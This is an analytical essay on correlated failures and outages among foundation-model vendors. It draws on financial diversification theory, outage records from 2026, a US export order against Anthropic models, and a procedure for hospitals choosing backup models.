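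Time-varying correlation models are harder to apply to foundation models. A GARCH model updates its estimates of variance, and in some forms correlation, from the latest returns, so the estimates rise after a shock and then gradually fall. A regime-switching model assumes that the market moves between a few states, such as calm and crisis, each with its own correlations. Ang and Chen found that regime-switching models best reproduced the extra correlation in falling markets, though none reproduced all of it.

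GARCH and regime-switching models learn from long series in which similar episodes recur. A foundation model version may last little more than a year, and its replacement is not a return to an earlier state. Fitting these methods to the old version's failures therefore helps little in predicting the new version's. Regime-switching is better suited to a workload that changes with the seasons, but a hospital can instead recalculate the joint failure rate for its winter mix of cases.

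Risk managers also use stressed correlations. They replace the estimated correlations with higher ones, either taken from a past crisis or assumed, and calculate how much the portfolio would lose. A hospital can go further and create the stress itself by collecting difficult cases, removing answer options, rephrasing requests and putting a bad answer into a shared record, then counting how often both models fail. For cases it didn't think to include, it can assume a correlation of 1, as if it had no backup, and judge whether its staff could cope.

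### Why unstable correlations matter less to investors

Investors still use Markowitz's method although returns are not stationary. Diversification usually helps them even when the estimates are poor, which may justify holding buyers of AI models to a higher standard. Longin and Solnik put the long-run correlation of the American stock market at 0.52 with Britain's and 0.27 with Japan's. Both are lower than is usual for two stocks from the same country. Even during crises, the corrected correlations with Hong Kong averaged 0.32.

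Ang and Chen calculated how much it costs an investor to overlook that two assets are more correlated when both fall. If that correlation is 0.10 higher than the investor believes, the mistake is equivalent to losing about 1% of their wealth, which is a real loss but hardly a reason to stop diversifying.

Underestimating a correlation matters much more for AI models than for investments. If the correlation turns out to be 0.6 instead of 0.2, the variance of an equally weighted pair of assets is a third higher than expected. Under the formula for failover pairs, two models that each fail on 5% of inputs fail together 2.6 times as often as expected. An investor also sees prices every day and can adjust the portfolio, while a hospital may not notice that both models were wrong until a patient is harmed.

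The objection is right that unstable correlations are no reason to rely on a single model. If two models fail equally often and the hospital can detect their failures, a backup never makes the system fail more often, whatever the correlation. Past results can also help the hospital decide which backup to try first. But accepting a pair because its joint failure rate was 1.2% last year is risky, since a new version, a different form of question or a shared record could more than double that rate.

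## Outages, government orders and shared suppliers

A hospital can estimate how often two vendors' services are down together only from past outages. By the 3/n rule, it would need about thirty years without a joint outage to rule out a rate of one per decade, and none of these services is nearly that old. However, the causes of an outage are easier to list in advance than the causes of a wrong answer. A buyer can often learn from contracts, company filings and laws which vendors depend on the same data centre or answer to the same government.

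### The morning of 3 September 2026

On that Thursday, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT had overlapping outages. The table combines the times from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), Tauschek's *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* (2026) and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, converted to US Eastern time.

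| Service | Trouble began | Trouble ended | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 9:23 or 9:26 | 12:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 9:30 | Shortly after 13:00 | An outage at its Memphis compute centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 10:43 | Fix at 11:17, resolved at 12:55 | A routing error |
| Gemini | About 10:45 | About 11:15 | None; Google did not confirm an outage |

Anthropic and OpenAI reported "elevated errors", so some requests still succeeded. By 11:49, most Claude models had recovered, but Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 had not (Schoon, 2026, *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages*). The evidence for a Gemini outage is user complaints and failed requests that outside monitors recorded.

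SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, which many reports still call xAI, apologised to Grok's users and to "our impacted compute partners". It did not name the partners, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). Anthropic is the obvious candidate, because Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) lists it as the user of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, under a May agreement for all of its capacity. According to SpaceX's stock-market filing, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic also has access to capacity at a second centre, Colossus II, and pays $1.25 billion a month.

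Google also rents capacity from SpaceX in Memphis and Southaven, but its contract starts in October 2026, according to the Memphis Flyer. Chowdhry's *Reported $920 Million-Per-Month Google Deal Highlights AI Infrastructure Strategy Ahead Of IPO* mentions a gradual build-up of capacity, so it is unclear whether Google was using any of it in September.

It is unclear whether the Memphis outage also took down Claude. Anthropic has not named an outside supplier as the cause, and SpaceXAI did not say which building failed. Grok and Claude may run in different buildings, because SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic after failing to connect it properly to its other data centres, according to a Bloomberg report recounted in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). A fault in a shared power supply or network could still have affected both. Anthropic also uses infrastructure from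 Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*, so losing Memphis would not necessarily stop Claude altogether.

The timing is some evidence of a shared cause. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives claude.ai's uptime as 99.4% over 90 days, or about 13 hours of downtime. If those hours came as thirteen outages at random times, the chance that one of them began within ten minutes of a given Grok outage would be 0.2%. If Grok had outages equally often, this would happen about once in ten years. Such coincidences would be more common if outages cluster in working hours, when demand is high and engineers are making changes. So the Memphis explanation for Claude is plausible but unproven.

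There is less evidence about ChatGPT. OpenAI blamed a routing error, and no public document seems to connect its service to Memphis. Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds showed no broad outage that morning, and neither did Cloudflare, which carries and protects internet traffic for many websites. None of the three AI companies seems to have published a fuller account since. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that SpaceX was still renting computing power to both companies in late November.

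### How one morning changes the correlation

Suppose a hospital had applied Markowitz's method to the outages of Claude and ChatGPT. Notebookcheck reports that ChatGPT was up 99.64% of the time over 90 days, which means it was down for about 8 hours. If outages at the two services were independent, both would be down at the same time for only 2.8 minutes in 90 days.

On the morning of 3 September, both had outages at the same time for 34 minutes if ChatGPT's ended when OpenAI applied its fix, or 93 minutes if it ended when OpenAI declared the incident resolved. Assuming this was the only overlap in the 90 days, the correlation between their outages is 0.05 for the shorter overlap and 0.15 for the longer one. A day earlier, the correlation would have been about zero. Ninety days later, that morning drops out of the record and the correlation returns to zero, although the vendors' suppliers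 may not have changed.

The figure also depends on how the hospital reaches the models. OpenAI listed 15 components of ChatGPT and four of Codex, its coding tool, as affected. A hospital that called OpenAI's models from its own software might not have lost its backup.

### Users who move to a rival

One vendor's outage can cause another's even if they share no supplier. Suppose four vendors each handle 100 requests a second and can handle up to 120. If one fails and half of its users move to the other three, each gets about 117 requests a second, which it can handle. If two fail and half of their users move, each remaining vendor gets 150 requests a second and has to refuse 30.

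Refused requests make the overload worse, because software usually retries them. If it retries each of the 30 refused requests three times, the load could reach 240 requests a second, twice the vendor's capacity. Automatic failover can also move requests to a rival within seconds, much faster than people would. A hospital's backup is therefore most likely to be overloaded when the hospital needs it.

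Tauschek suggests that users moving from a failed service to its rivals may explain part of what happened on 3 September. The timing fits, since ChatGPT's trouble began 80 minutes after Claude's, at almost the same time as the complaints about Gemini. But demand was also rising that morning as Americans started work. A routing error is also a different fault from an overload, though extra traffic might have exposed it. Only the vendors' traffic records could settle the question. Moving users are a poor explanation for the failures of Claude and Grok, which came within minutes of each other.

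Agents make failover even harder. Tauschek notes that a request from an agent may represent several minutes of work and changes the agent has already made in other software. If a backup restarts the job from the beginning, it could pay the same invoice twice.

### The order of 12 June 2026

In June 2026 the US government cut off two models whose service was working normally. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before exporting its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, or giving any foreign person access to them, including its own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter as a company-specific order.

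The letter arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and the company had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, including Americans. It presumably had no quick way to check each user's nationality.

An official told Axios that the department acted after another company claimed it could jailbreak Mythos, or get around its safeguards (Axios, *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* traces the warning to an Amazon researcher and says the weakness was in Fable 5. Anthropic replied that the technique had found only minor, already known software flaws, which other public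 models could also find.

After about two weeks, the department allowed some trusted partners to use Mythos again. It lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026), and Anthropic restored customers' access to Fable 5 the next day (*Fable’s Return and Fallout*). The models had been unavailable to most customers for 19 days, about 35 times as long as claude.ai's 13 hours of downtime in 90 days.

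Past outage records could not have warned a buyer about the restriction, because a correlation calculated from them would have put the risk at zero. *The case for keeping your AI options open* (Dunham, 2026) reports that Koren, Kurland and Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, called the restriction unprecedented for the AI industry in *The Department of Commerce Restricted Access to Anthropic's Latest Models*.

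Either a second vendor or an older Anthropic model would have protected a hospital that relied on Fable 5, because the letter applied only to Anthropic and the company kept all its other models running. An older Anthropic model was a much worse backup on 3 September, because the outage hit several Claude models at once. The table compares four backups for a hospital whose main model is Anthropic's newest. The last column covers a hypothetical order against the newest models of every American vendor.

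| Backup | Outage of 3 September | Order of 12 June | Order against all American vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| An older Anthropic model | Unreliable for up to three hours | Available | Available |
| The newest Grok model | Unavailable | Available | Unavailable |
| OpenAI's newest model, through ChatGPT | Unreliable for at least 34 minutes | Available | Unavailable |
| A model on the hospital's own computers | Available | Available | Available |

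The government could issue an order against several vendors. Anthropic argued that applying the standard behind the June order to everyone would stop all new releases by the leading developers, and said OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could already do what the government was worried about. In Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute expects people to see future OpenAI and Google models as potential security risks too, so the government might cut off access to them. HSF Kramer mentions reports that officials were already intervening in another release. But the government reversed the June order within three weeks, and Chatham House calls its approach volatile, so nobody can reliably estimate how likely an order against several vendors is.

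Hospitals outside the United States have more reason to worry, because export controls target foreigners. For them, Claude and GPT share a risk that a model from another country might avoid. Michael Pelosi of Cohere, a Canadian vendor, told an audience in September that buyers should hold the "off switch" themselves. Cohere gains if buyers agree, because it sells an alternative to the American models, but the June order supports Pelosi's point. A foreign vendor may still depend on American chips or cloud services, so a different order could affect it.

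### Exposures to shared causes

Investors have a method for risks of this sort. A factor model describes each asset by its exposures, which are numbers for how strongly it responds to a few shared causes, or factors, such as interest rates and the oil price. With 100 shares and five factors, an investor estimates 500 exposures instead of 4,950 covariances. If the factors vary independently and the rest of each asset's risk is its own, the covariance of two assets is

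sum over factors of (first asset's exposure × second asset's exposure × variance of the factor).

The same idea works for vendors. Let q be the share of the time that a factor is failing, such as a cloud region that is down. Let e₁ and e₂ be the chances that each vendor is down while the factor is failing, and let p₁ and p₂ be the vendors' total shares of downtime. If factor failures are rare and independent, and the vendors respond to each one independently, then approximately

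P(both down) = p₁p₂ + sum over factors of (q × e₁ × e₂)

A factor adds nothing to the sum unless both vendors are exposed to it. For AI vendors, a buyer would look at least at these five:

- **Cloud.** In October 2025 a fault in one region of Amazon's cloud lasted over 14 hours and disrupted ChatGPT, among many other services.
- **Chips.** Anthropic rents about 325,000 Nvidia chips from SpaceX, and Google agreed to rent about 110,000, according to Fortune (2026). A supplier can also withdraw. Either side can end the Anthropic contract on 90 days' notice, and Elon Musk has reserved the right to take the computers back if Anthropic's AI harms humanity, as Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, records.
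- **Network services.** In November 2025 Cloudflare sent a faulty file to its whole network and disrupted traffic for about three hours.
- **Jurisdiction.** One government can order several vendors to stop.
- **Upstream model.** Some vendors build their products on another vendor's model. Tata Consultancy Services, for example, has agreed to build products on Claude for healthcare and banking clients.

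Suppose a hospital uses vendor A and is choosing between B and C as a backup. Each of the three vendors is down 0.5% of the time. B is in the same country as A and uses the same cloud, while C is abroad and uses a different one. All the numbers in the table are invented. The jurisdiction figure corresponds to a 19-day order against every vendor in A's country once in fifty years.

| Factor | Share of time failing | A's exposure | B's exposure | C's exposure | Adds to A and B | Adds to A and C |
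|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | 0.04% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.010% | 0 |
| Chips | 0.01% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0025% | 0.0025% |
| Network services | 0.02% | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.020% | 0.010% |
| Jurisdiction | 0.10% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.100% | 0 |

Including the 0.0025% expected by chance, A and B are both down 0.135% of the time and A and C 0.015%, so choosing C as the backup instead of B cuts joint downtime to one-ninth. Most of the difference comes from the government order, because a single 19-day suspension causes more downtime than decades of short outages. Even if such an order came only once in 500 years, it would add 0.010%, four times the joint downtime expected by chance.

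None of the three uses another's model. If C's product secretly ran on A's model, C would be down whenever A was, and both would be down together 0.5% of the time. The hospital should therefore first ask whose model each product runs on.

A buyer can also update exposure estimates before anything fails. Google already supplies infrastructure to Anthropic, and under Google's contract with SpaceX, Claude and Gemini may also both depend on SpaceX's data centres from October 2026. A buyer could have raised the estimate for that pair as soon as SpaceX disclosed the contract, whereas a correlation calculated from past outages would not have changed until the first shared outage.

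The list is the weak point because it can miss a vendor's own suppliers. In June 2025 Cloudflare lost several services for two hours and 28 minutes because they depended on storage that failed along with Google's cloud. A customer who bought from both companies would have needed to know about Cloudflare's suppliers to expect this. The tools for noticing an outage can also fail from the same cause. When Amazon's storage service failed in 2017, so did the software that Amazon's staff used to update its status page. The exposures are also mostly guesses, since vendors rarely publish how much of their service would survive the loss of one supplier.

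### The common-cause fraction

Safety engineers use a cruder method for duplicated equipment such as pumps and valves. They assume that a set share of each component's failures, the common-cause fraction, comes from causes that hit all the copies at once. They take the fraction from records of similar equipment, or from a checklist of how well the designers separated the copies. If c is the fraction and p is each component's share of downtime, then for rare failures

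P(both down) = cp + ((1 − c)p)²

The first term covers the shared causes, and the second is the chance that both fail separately at the same time.

Suppose two vendors are each down 0.5% of the time, close to the average of the reported figures for ChatGPT and claude.ai, and 10% of that downtime comes from shared causes. The first term is 0.05% and the second is 0.45% squared, or about 0.002%. The vendors are down together about 0.05% of the time, about twenty times the 0.0025% expected if their outages were independent. The table gives the joint downtime per year for several values of the fraction that comes from shared causes.

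| Common-cause fraction | Two vendors both down | Three vendors all down |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 minutes | 4 seconds |
| 1% | 39 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 5% | 2.4 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 10% | 4.6 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 20% | 8.9 hours | 8.8 hours |

One vendor alone would be down for about 44 hours a year, so a second is well worth having even if the fraction of failures with shared causes is 20%. A third hardly helps once that fraction reaches 5%, because the shared causes stop it too. For rare failures, the fraction nearly equals the correlation in the formula for failover pairs, which is 0.0995 in the 10% example. But an engineer can choose the fraction by judgment before any joint failure has happened.

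There is no long record for AI vendors, like those for industrial equipment, from which to estimate this fraction. The overlap between the Claude and ChatGPT outages on 3 September corresponds to somewhere between 5% and 15%, but that comes from a single morning, and the overlap may have been a coincidence. A hospital could instead try several values and ask whether its staff could cope with the joint downtime at the highest one. It should also ask how that downtime would be spread over time, because an average of 4.6 hours a year could mean a short outage every few months or a 19-day suspension once a century.

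The fraction is also the same for every pair of vendors, so if B and C have the same downtime, they look equally good as backups for A. The hospital can use exposures to tell them apart, and add a common-cause fraction for the causes missing from its list. A 5% fraction adds 0.025 percentage points to each pair's joint downtime, raising it to 0.16% for A and B and 0.04% for A and C. C is still the better backup, but by a factor of four instead of nine.

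## When every organisation diversifies in the same way

A hospital that checks which suppliers its vendors share might rent A's model and keep C's as a backup. Other hospitals with the same information will probably choose A and C too. Each then has a good pair, but they all lose service at the same time whenever A and C fail together. Keeping one hospital's models from failing together can therefore conflict with keeping many hospitals from failing together.

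### Two hospitals and two models

Suppose two hospitals in a city can use models A and B for triage, and each model fails 5% of the time, independently of the other. The hospitals could use different models, both could rely on A alone, or each could use both models. If a hospital uses both, its triage might stop when either model fails, or only when both fail, as in a failover pair.

| Arrangement | Either failure stops triage: one given hospital stops | Either failure stops triage: both hospitals stop | Only a double failure stops triage: one given hospital stops | Only a double failure stops triage: both hospitals stop |
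|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each uses a different model | 5% | 0.25% | 5% | 0.25% |
| Both use A and B | 9.75% | 9.75% | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| Both use A alone | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

If triage stops when either model fails, using both models nearly doubles each hospital's risk of a stop and makes a joint stop 39 times as likely. If it stops only when both fail, each hospital's risk falls to a twentieth of what it was, and the chance of a joint stop stays at 0.25%. The hospitals now always stop together, so neither can take the other's patients, but the city is without triage no more often than before.

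Sharing both models is therefore bad for everyone in the first case and harmless in the second. The two aims conflict between these cases, when a hospital can cope with losing part of its service but not most of it. Banks are usually in that position too.

### Banks that hold the same mixed portfolio

Wagner (2010), in *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises*, showed that diversification lowers each bank's probability of failure but makes a crisis across the whole system more likely. Suppose there are two banks and two assets, and a bank fails if its portfolio loses more than some limit. If each bank holds a different asset, both banks fail only when both assets lose more than the limit. If each bank holds half of both assets, both banks fail whenever the average loss exceeds the limit. This happens whenever both assets lose more than the limit, but also when one loses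 so much that the average exceeds the limit even though the other loses little.

The same thing can happen with AI vendors. Suppose that each day, each of two vendors independently has a 4.5% chance of dropping half of its requests and a 0.5% chance of dropping all of them. Triage stops at any hospital that loses at least half of its requests.

| Arrangement | One given hospital stops | Both hospitals stop |
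|---|---|---|
| Each uses a different vendor | 5% | 0.25% |
| Both split requests equally between the vendors | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Each sends 75% to its main vendor and 25% to the other | 0.725% | 0.25% |

The equal split reduces each hospital's risk of stopping by three quarters but makes a joint stop almost five times as likely. If one hospital stopping does 1 unit of harm, and both stopping on the same day does K units beyond the harm of the two separate stops, the average daily harm is 0.1 + 0.0025K with different vendors and 0.024 + 0.012K with the equal split. The equal split is worse once K exceeds 8, which means that a joint stop does more than ten times the harm of a single one. That is conceivable for the only two emergency departments in a city, but much less so for hospitals at opposite ends of a country. Wagner similarly concludes that full diversification is no longer best when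 a systemic crisis has costs beyond those of the separate failures. The best amount of diversification may then be arbitrarily low.

Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011), in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*, proposed that regulators encourage "diverse diversification", in which banks spread their risks in different ways. In their model systems, the expected cost of multiple failures depended largely on how much risk the banks carried and how much they differed from each other. The last row of the table is an example of diverse diversification. If one vendor drops everything, triage stops only at the hospital that mainly uses it, and the other hospital loses a quarter of its requests. Both stop only if both vendors have trouble. The uneven split does best on both individual and joint stops here because the limit is exactly half. In other cases, hospitals might have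 to accept slightly more risk of their own to make a joint stop less likely. Both papers study model banks, so they show that the conflict can occur but don't measure how much it contributed to any real crisis.

Failover pairs raise a similar problem when there are more than two models to choose from. If models A, B, C and D each fail independently 5% of the time, two hospitals that both use A and B stop together 0.25% of the time, or one time in 400. If the second hospital uses C and D instead, both stop only one time in 160,000. Correlated errors and shared suppliers would make the real difference much smaller, but it could still be worth having. If C and D failed together 0.3% of the time, only the second hospital would stop more often because of the switch, while patients at both hospitals would benefit from fewer simultaneous stoppages. A hospital that looks only at its own failure rate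 would stay with A and B.

### Many firms, one algorithm

In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. People usually worry that an unexpected shock will hit all of them at once, as one disease can destroy a crop that every farmer grows. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a monoculture can make decisions worse even without a shock.

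In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of applicants. A firm can rank the applicants with its own recruiter or with a shared algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked applicant still available.

In a simplified version, two firms choose among three applicants, one of whom is strong. Each firm's recruiter independently ranks the strong applicant first half the time and last otherwise. The algorithm ranks the strong applicant first 70% of the time and last otherwise. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the strong applicant.

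| The firm uses | Rival uses its own recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own recruiter | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| The algorithm | 52.5% | 35% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then hires the strong applicant 35% of the time, down from 37.5% when both used recruiters. When the algorithm is wrong, both firms pass over the strong applicant, whereas a second recruiter might not have made the same mistake as the first. The firms together do best if only one uses the algorithm. The strong applicant then gets a job 85% of the time, compared with 75% when both use recruiters and 70% when both use the algorithm.

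Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions, however accurate recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm with this effect. The first condition is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best applicant, the first choice in either ranking is on average better than its second choice. The second is that a firm does better when the rival that chooses before it is less accurate.

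*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) bounds the loss for any number of firms and sources of advice. (Raghavan's co-author is Jon Kleinberg.) If no firm can gain by changing its source, the total value of the people hired is at least half of what the best choice of sources would achieve. The proof has two cases, based on the people the firms would hire under that best choice. If rivals who choose earlier already hire enough of these people to account for at least half of their total value, the firms together have half the value. Otherwise, at least half of the value is still available, and firms could get it by switching to the best sources. Since no firm gains by switching, they must already be getting at least as much.

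Kleinberg and colleagues find this reassuring. Half of the best possible result is the worst case, and in the example the firms get 70/85, or 82%. But the guarantee requires every source to be more likely than not to rank any two applicants correctly. A systematic bias shared by the sources weakens the guarantee, and a strong enough bias removes it entirely.

These results concern firms that compete for the same people. One hospital's triage decisions don't take patients away from another, so sharing a more accurate model doesn't lower the average quality of triage. Sharing a model can still harm patients who seek a second opinion, because the second hospital may repeat the first one's mistake.

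### People whom every system gets wrong

Suppose three lenders each refuse 5% of creditworthy applicants. If all three use the same model, one creditworthy applicant in 20 is refused by all of them. If their models fail independently, that happens to one in 8,000. A regulator who checks each lender separately would see the same 5% refusal rate in both cases.

*Picking on the Same Person* measures this effect as the share of people who get a bad outcome from every system, divided by the share expected if the systems failed independently. For the three lenders with one model, the ratio is 400. In the paper's experiments on standard fairness datasets, systems trained on the same data reliably had higher ratios. The effects of sharing a foundation model were mixed and depended heavily on how developers adapted the model to each task.

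Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, examined commercial systems that classify images, speech and text. In every setting they studied, there were some inputs on which all the available systems failed. When a vendor improved its system, it mostly gained on inputs a competitor's system already classified correctly, and rarely reduced the number that every system got wrong. Neither study counted real applicants whom every employer or lender had turned away, and both are older than the models companies rent today. The studies show that the mechanism exists, but they don't measure how many people it now shuts out of jobs or loans.

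### What financial regulators recommend

Regulators have concentrated on shared suppliers, which are easier to count than shared mistakes. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, published *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*. The report recommends that national authorities monitor AI more closely and suggests indicators to collect, including how far banks depend on a few suppliers. It found that a lack of data was hindering this monitoring, and it does not estimate how often banks' models would fail together.

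The Bank of England warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) that a weakness in a widely used model could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and misprice credit. It also worried that firms might be unable to move quickly if a major AI supplier failed. In a 2024 survey it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority, the three most common model suppliers made up 44% of the model suppliers that firms named, and the three most common cloud suppliers made up 73% of the cloud suppliers. These figures measure concentration, but a bank that uses a supplier outside the top three could still have a model that makes the same mistakes.

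The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and insurers to keep a register of their technology contracts, assess whether they depend too much on one supplier, and prepare to leave suppliers that support critical functions. European supervisors use the registers to decide which suppliers are critical to the financial system, and then oversee those suppliers directly. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company that mainly sells foundation models. The registers could help supervisors find common suppliers before an outage like that of 3 September 2026, but contracts don't show whether two models misread the same loan application.

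In a workshop paper published on the website of the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the EU's financial system, Kerbl (2025) warns that institutions could end up with common exposures if they use the same AI systems to choose investments. A later report for the board's scientific committee analyses eleven features of AI that influence systemic risk, including concentration among a small number of companies, according to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Does AI create new systemic risks in finance?* Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues summarise that work in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* and stress that the views are their own. The work analyses how harm might arise but doesn't provide the number a supervisor would need.

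A supervisor could get that number fairly easily by having every bank it oversees run its model on the same few thousand past loan applications, then counting the applications that most of the models got wrong.

### Insurers and the Zurich report

Insurers have a direct interest in the answer. An insurer's total bill is the sum of its customers' claims, so Markowitz's formula applies exactly. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, and each has a 1% chance of making an AI-related claim of the same size in a given year. The insurer expects ten claims. If the claims are independent, the standard deviation is about 3. If the correlation between any two companies' claims is only 0.05, the standard deviation rises to about 22, and the insurer needs far more capital even though it still expects ten claims.

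The Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published *The AI Resilience Challenge* in November 2026. According to *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026), it distinguishes two ways losses can spread. Concentration risk arises when many organisations rely on the same providers, models or infrastructure, so that one disruption affects them all. Correlation risk arises when separate systems have similar data, design or decision logic and therefore fail in similar ways, even if no supplier has an outage. Correlation risk may become visible only when unrelated companies face similar complaints, claims or lawsuits.

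The researchers also sort risks into four zones, according to how well people understand them and how widely losses could spread:

1. limited, understandable losses that existing insurance can in principle cover
2. risks with a known cause that can hit many companies at once
3. errors that are hard to understand, where it is unclear who is liable
4. systemic risks whose size and causes hardly anyone can determine in advance.

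A risk can move from one zone to another as companies adopt AI more widely or get better at controlling it.

Zurich recommends that organisations map their AI dependencies beyond their direct suppliers, make someone accountable for each system, and limit what the systems may do. It also recommends that they test whether they can keep critical work going, override AI decisions and switch to an alternative. Zurich suggests that insurers and governments may have to share the cost of the largest losses, as some countries do for terrorism and natural disasters.

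The evidence for this comes from 50 interviews conducted between July and September 2026, 36 with Zurich's own executives and 14 with outside specialists. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) points out that the study doesn't measure how often systemic AI failures happen or what they cost. Its main example of a shared dependency, the faulty security update that disabled about 8.5 million devices in 2024, had nothing to do with AI. The interviews are decent evidence of what a large insurer worries about, but a hospital can't use them to judge whether correlation risk is big enough to change its choice of vendor.

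Insurance prices might eventually provide better evidence. Zurich lists rising premiums, lower limits on cover, new exclusions and stricter demands for documentation as possible signs that a risk is becoming unmanageable. But Cueto cites an August Reuters report that QBE, MSIG, Beazley and other insurers were mainly clarifying how their existing cyber policies apply to AI instead of adding exclusions.

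### The case for one well-tested model

Every hospital might reasonably use the same model, most obviously because it is the most accurate. Suppose the best model fails 2% of the time, while two hospitals using different models would each have a failure rate of 5%. With the same costs as before, sharing the best model costs 0.04 + 0.02K and using different models costs 0.1 + 0.0025K. Sharing costs less unless K exceeds about 3.4.

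K is close to zero for many wrong answers. If a model misses drug interactions at two hospitals on the same day, neither patient is worse off because of the other error. In such cases, fewer mistakes are better even if they coincide. K is large when hospitals depend on each other's spare capacity, as in an outage, or when an epidemic with unusual symptoms makes every hospital misjudge the same kind of patient in the same week.

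Hospitals that use the same model can also learn from each other's incidents. Suppose a flaw affects one case in 10,000, each hospital triages 20,000 patients a year, and staff notice one in ten of the resulting mistakes. A hospital on its own would take five years on average to notice the flaw. Thirty hospitals that use the same model and share reports would take two months. If each hospital used a different model, a report from one might not help the others. Boeing made a similar judgment when it decided against diverse software for the 777.

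This works only if the hospitals share reports, and if the vendor fixes the flaw or the hospitals can work around it. It also doesn't protect against a government order to switch the model off everywhere at once.

Hospitals can keep much of the benefit of a common model and still stop together less often if they use the same main model but different backups. Suppose two hospitals both use A, one has B as its backup and the other has C, and all three models fail independently 5% of the time. Each hospital still stops 0.25% of the time, but both stop only when all three models fail, which happens 0.0125% of the time, a twentieth of the rate with a common backup. A backup helps only if staff or software notice that A has failed.

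## A procedure for choosing a set of models

A hospital usually has only a few models to choose from, so it doesn't need an optimiser and can compare them directly in ten steps. The steps are for a hospital that wants a backup for its main triage model, but a bank could follow them for loan decisions.

1. Define the failure that matters. A backup that protects against outages may still repeat the main model's wrong answers, so the hospital has to count each kind of failure separately.
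2. Decide how the system will combine the models. Weakly correlated failures help a failover pair but harm a chain in which every step must succeed.
3. Drop every model that the hospital wouldn't use on its own. During an outage of the main model, the backup does all the work.
4. List the suppliers and governments that each remaining model depends on, and drop any backup that would stop together with the main model. This is cheaper than testing, so it comes first.
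5. Run the remaining models on the same recent cases from the hospital's own workload, in the form of answer that staff will use. Easy cases produce few joint failures, so the set needs plenty of hard ones. If the hospital adds extra hard cases, it has to weight the results by how common such cases really are.
6. Count the cases on which each pair fails together, and calculate an interval for each rate. For a failover pair, this is the failure rate that remains when the software detects every failure of the main model.
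7. Repeat the count on a stress set of unusual cases, because a pair that does well in ordinary weeks may not do well in an epidemic.
8. Choose by a rule set before the tests, then check the chosen pair on new cases against the best single model. The winner of a comparison has often been lucky.
9. Retest whenever either model changes.
10. Keep a fallback that uses no foundation model, for cases that defeat both models and for times when neither is available.

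Nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, recommends a similar one, which also starts with accuracy and ends with a comparison against the best single model, and says that it has no experimental validation. (This is Donghwan Kim, who did not work on the comparison of over 350 models by Kim, Garg and colleagues.)

Step 5 is necessary because a model's description can mislead. *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems* (Marjanović, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared a small Llama model with two specialist versions, one for physics and one for chemistry. The ordinary model did at least as well in every science subject, and its lead was clearest in physics and chemistry.

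### An invented example

Suppose four candidates remain after step 4, and the hospital tests them on 1,000 cases. Model A fails on 30, B on 32, C on 50 and D on 34. A is the most accurate, so it becomes the main model. The table compares the possible backups.

| Backup for A | Fails alone or with A, of 1,000 | Fails together with A, of 1,000 | Correlation with A | Fails together with A, of 200 stress cases |
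|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 32 | 18 | 0.57 | – |
| C | 50 | 6 | 0.12 | 14 |
| D | 34 | 9 | 0.26 | 8 |

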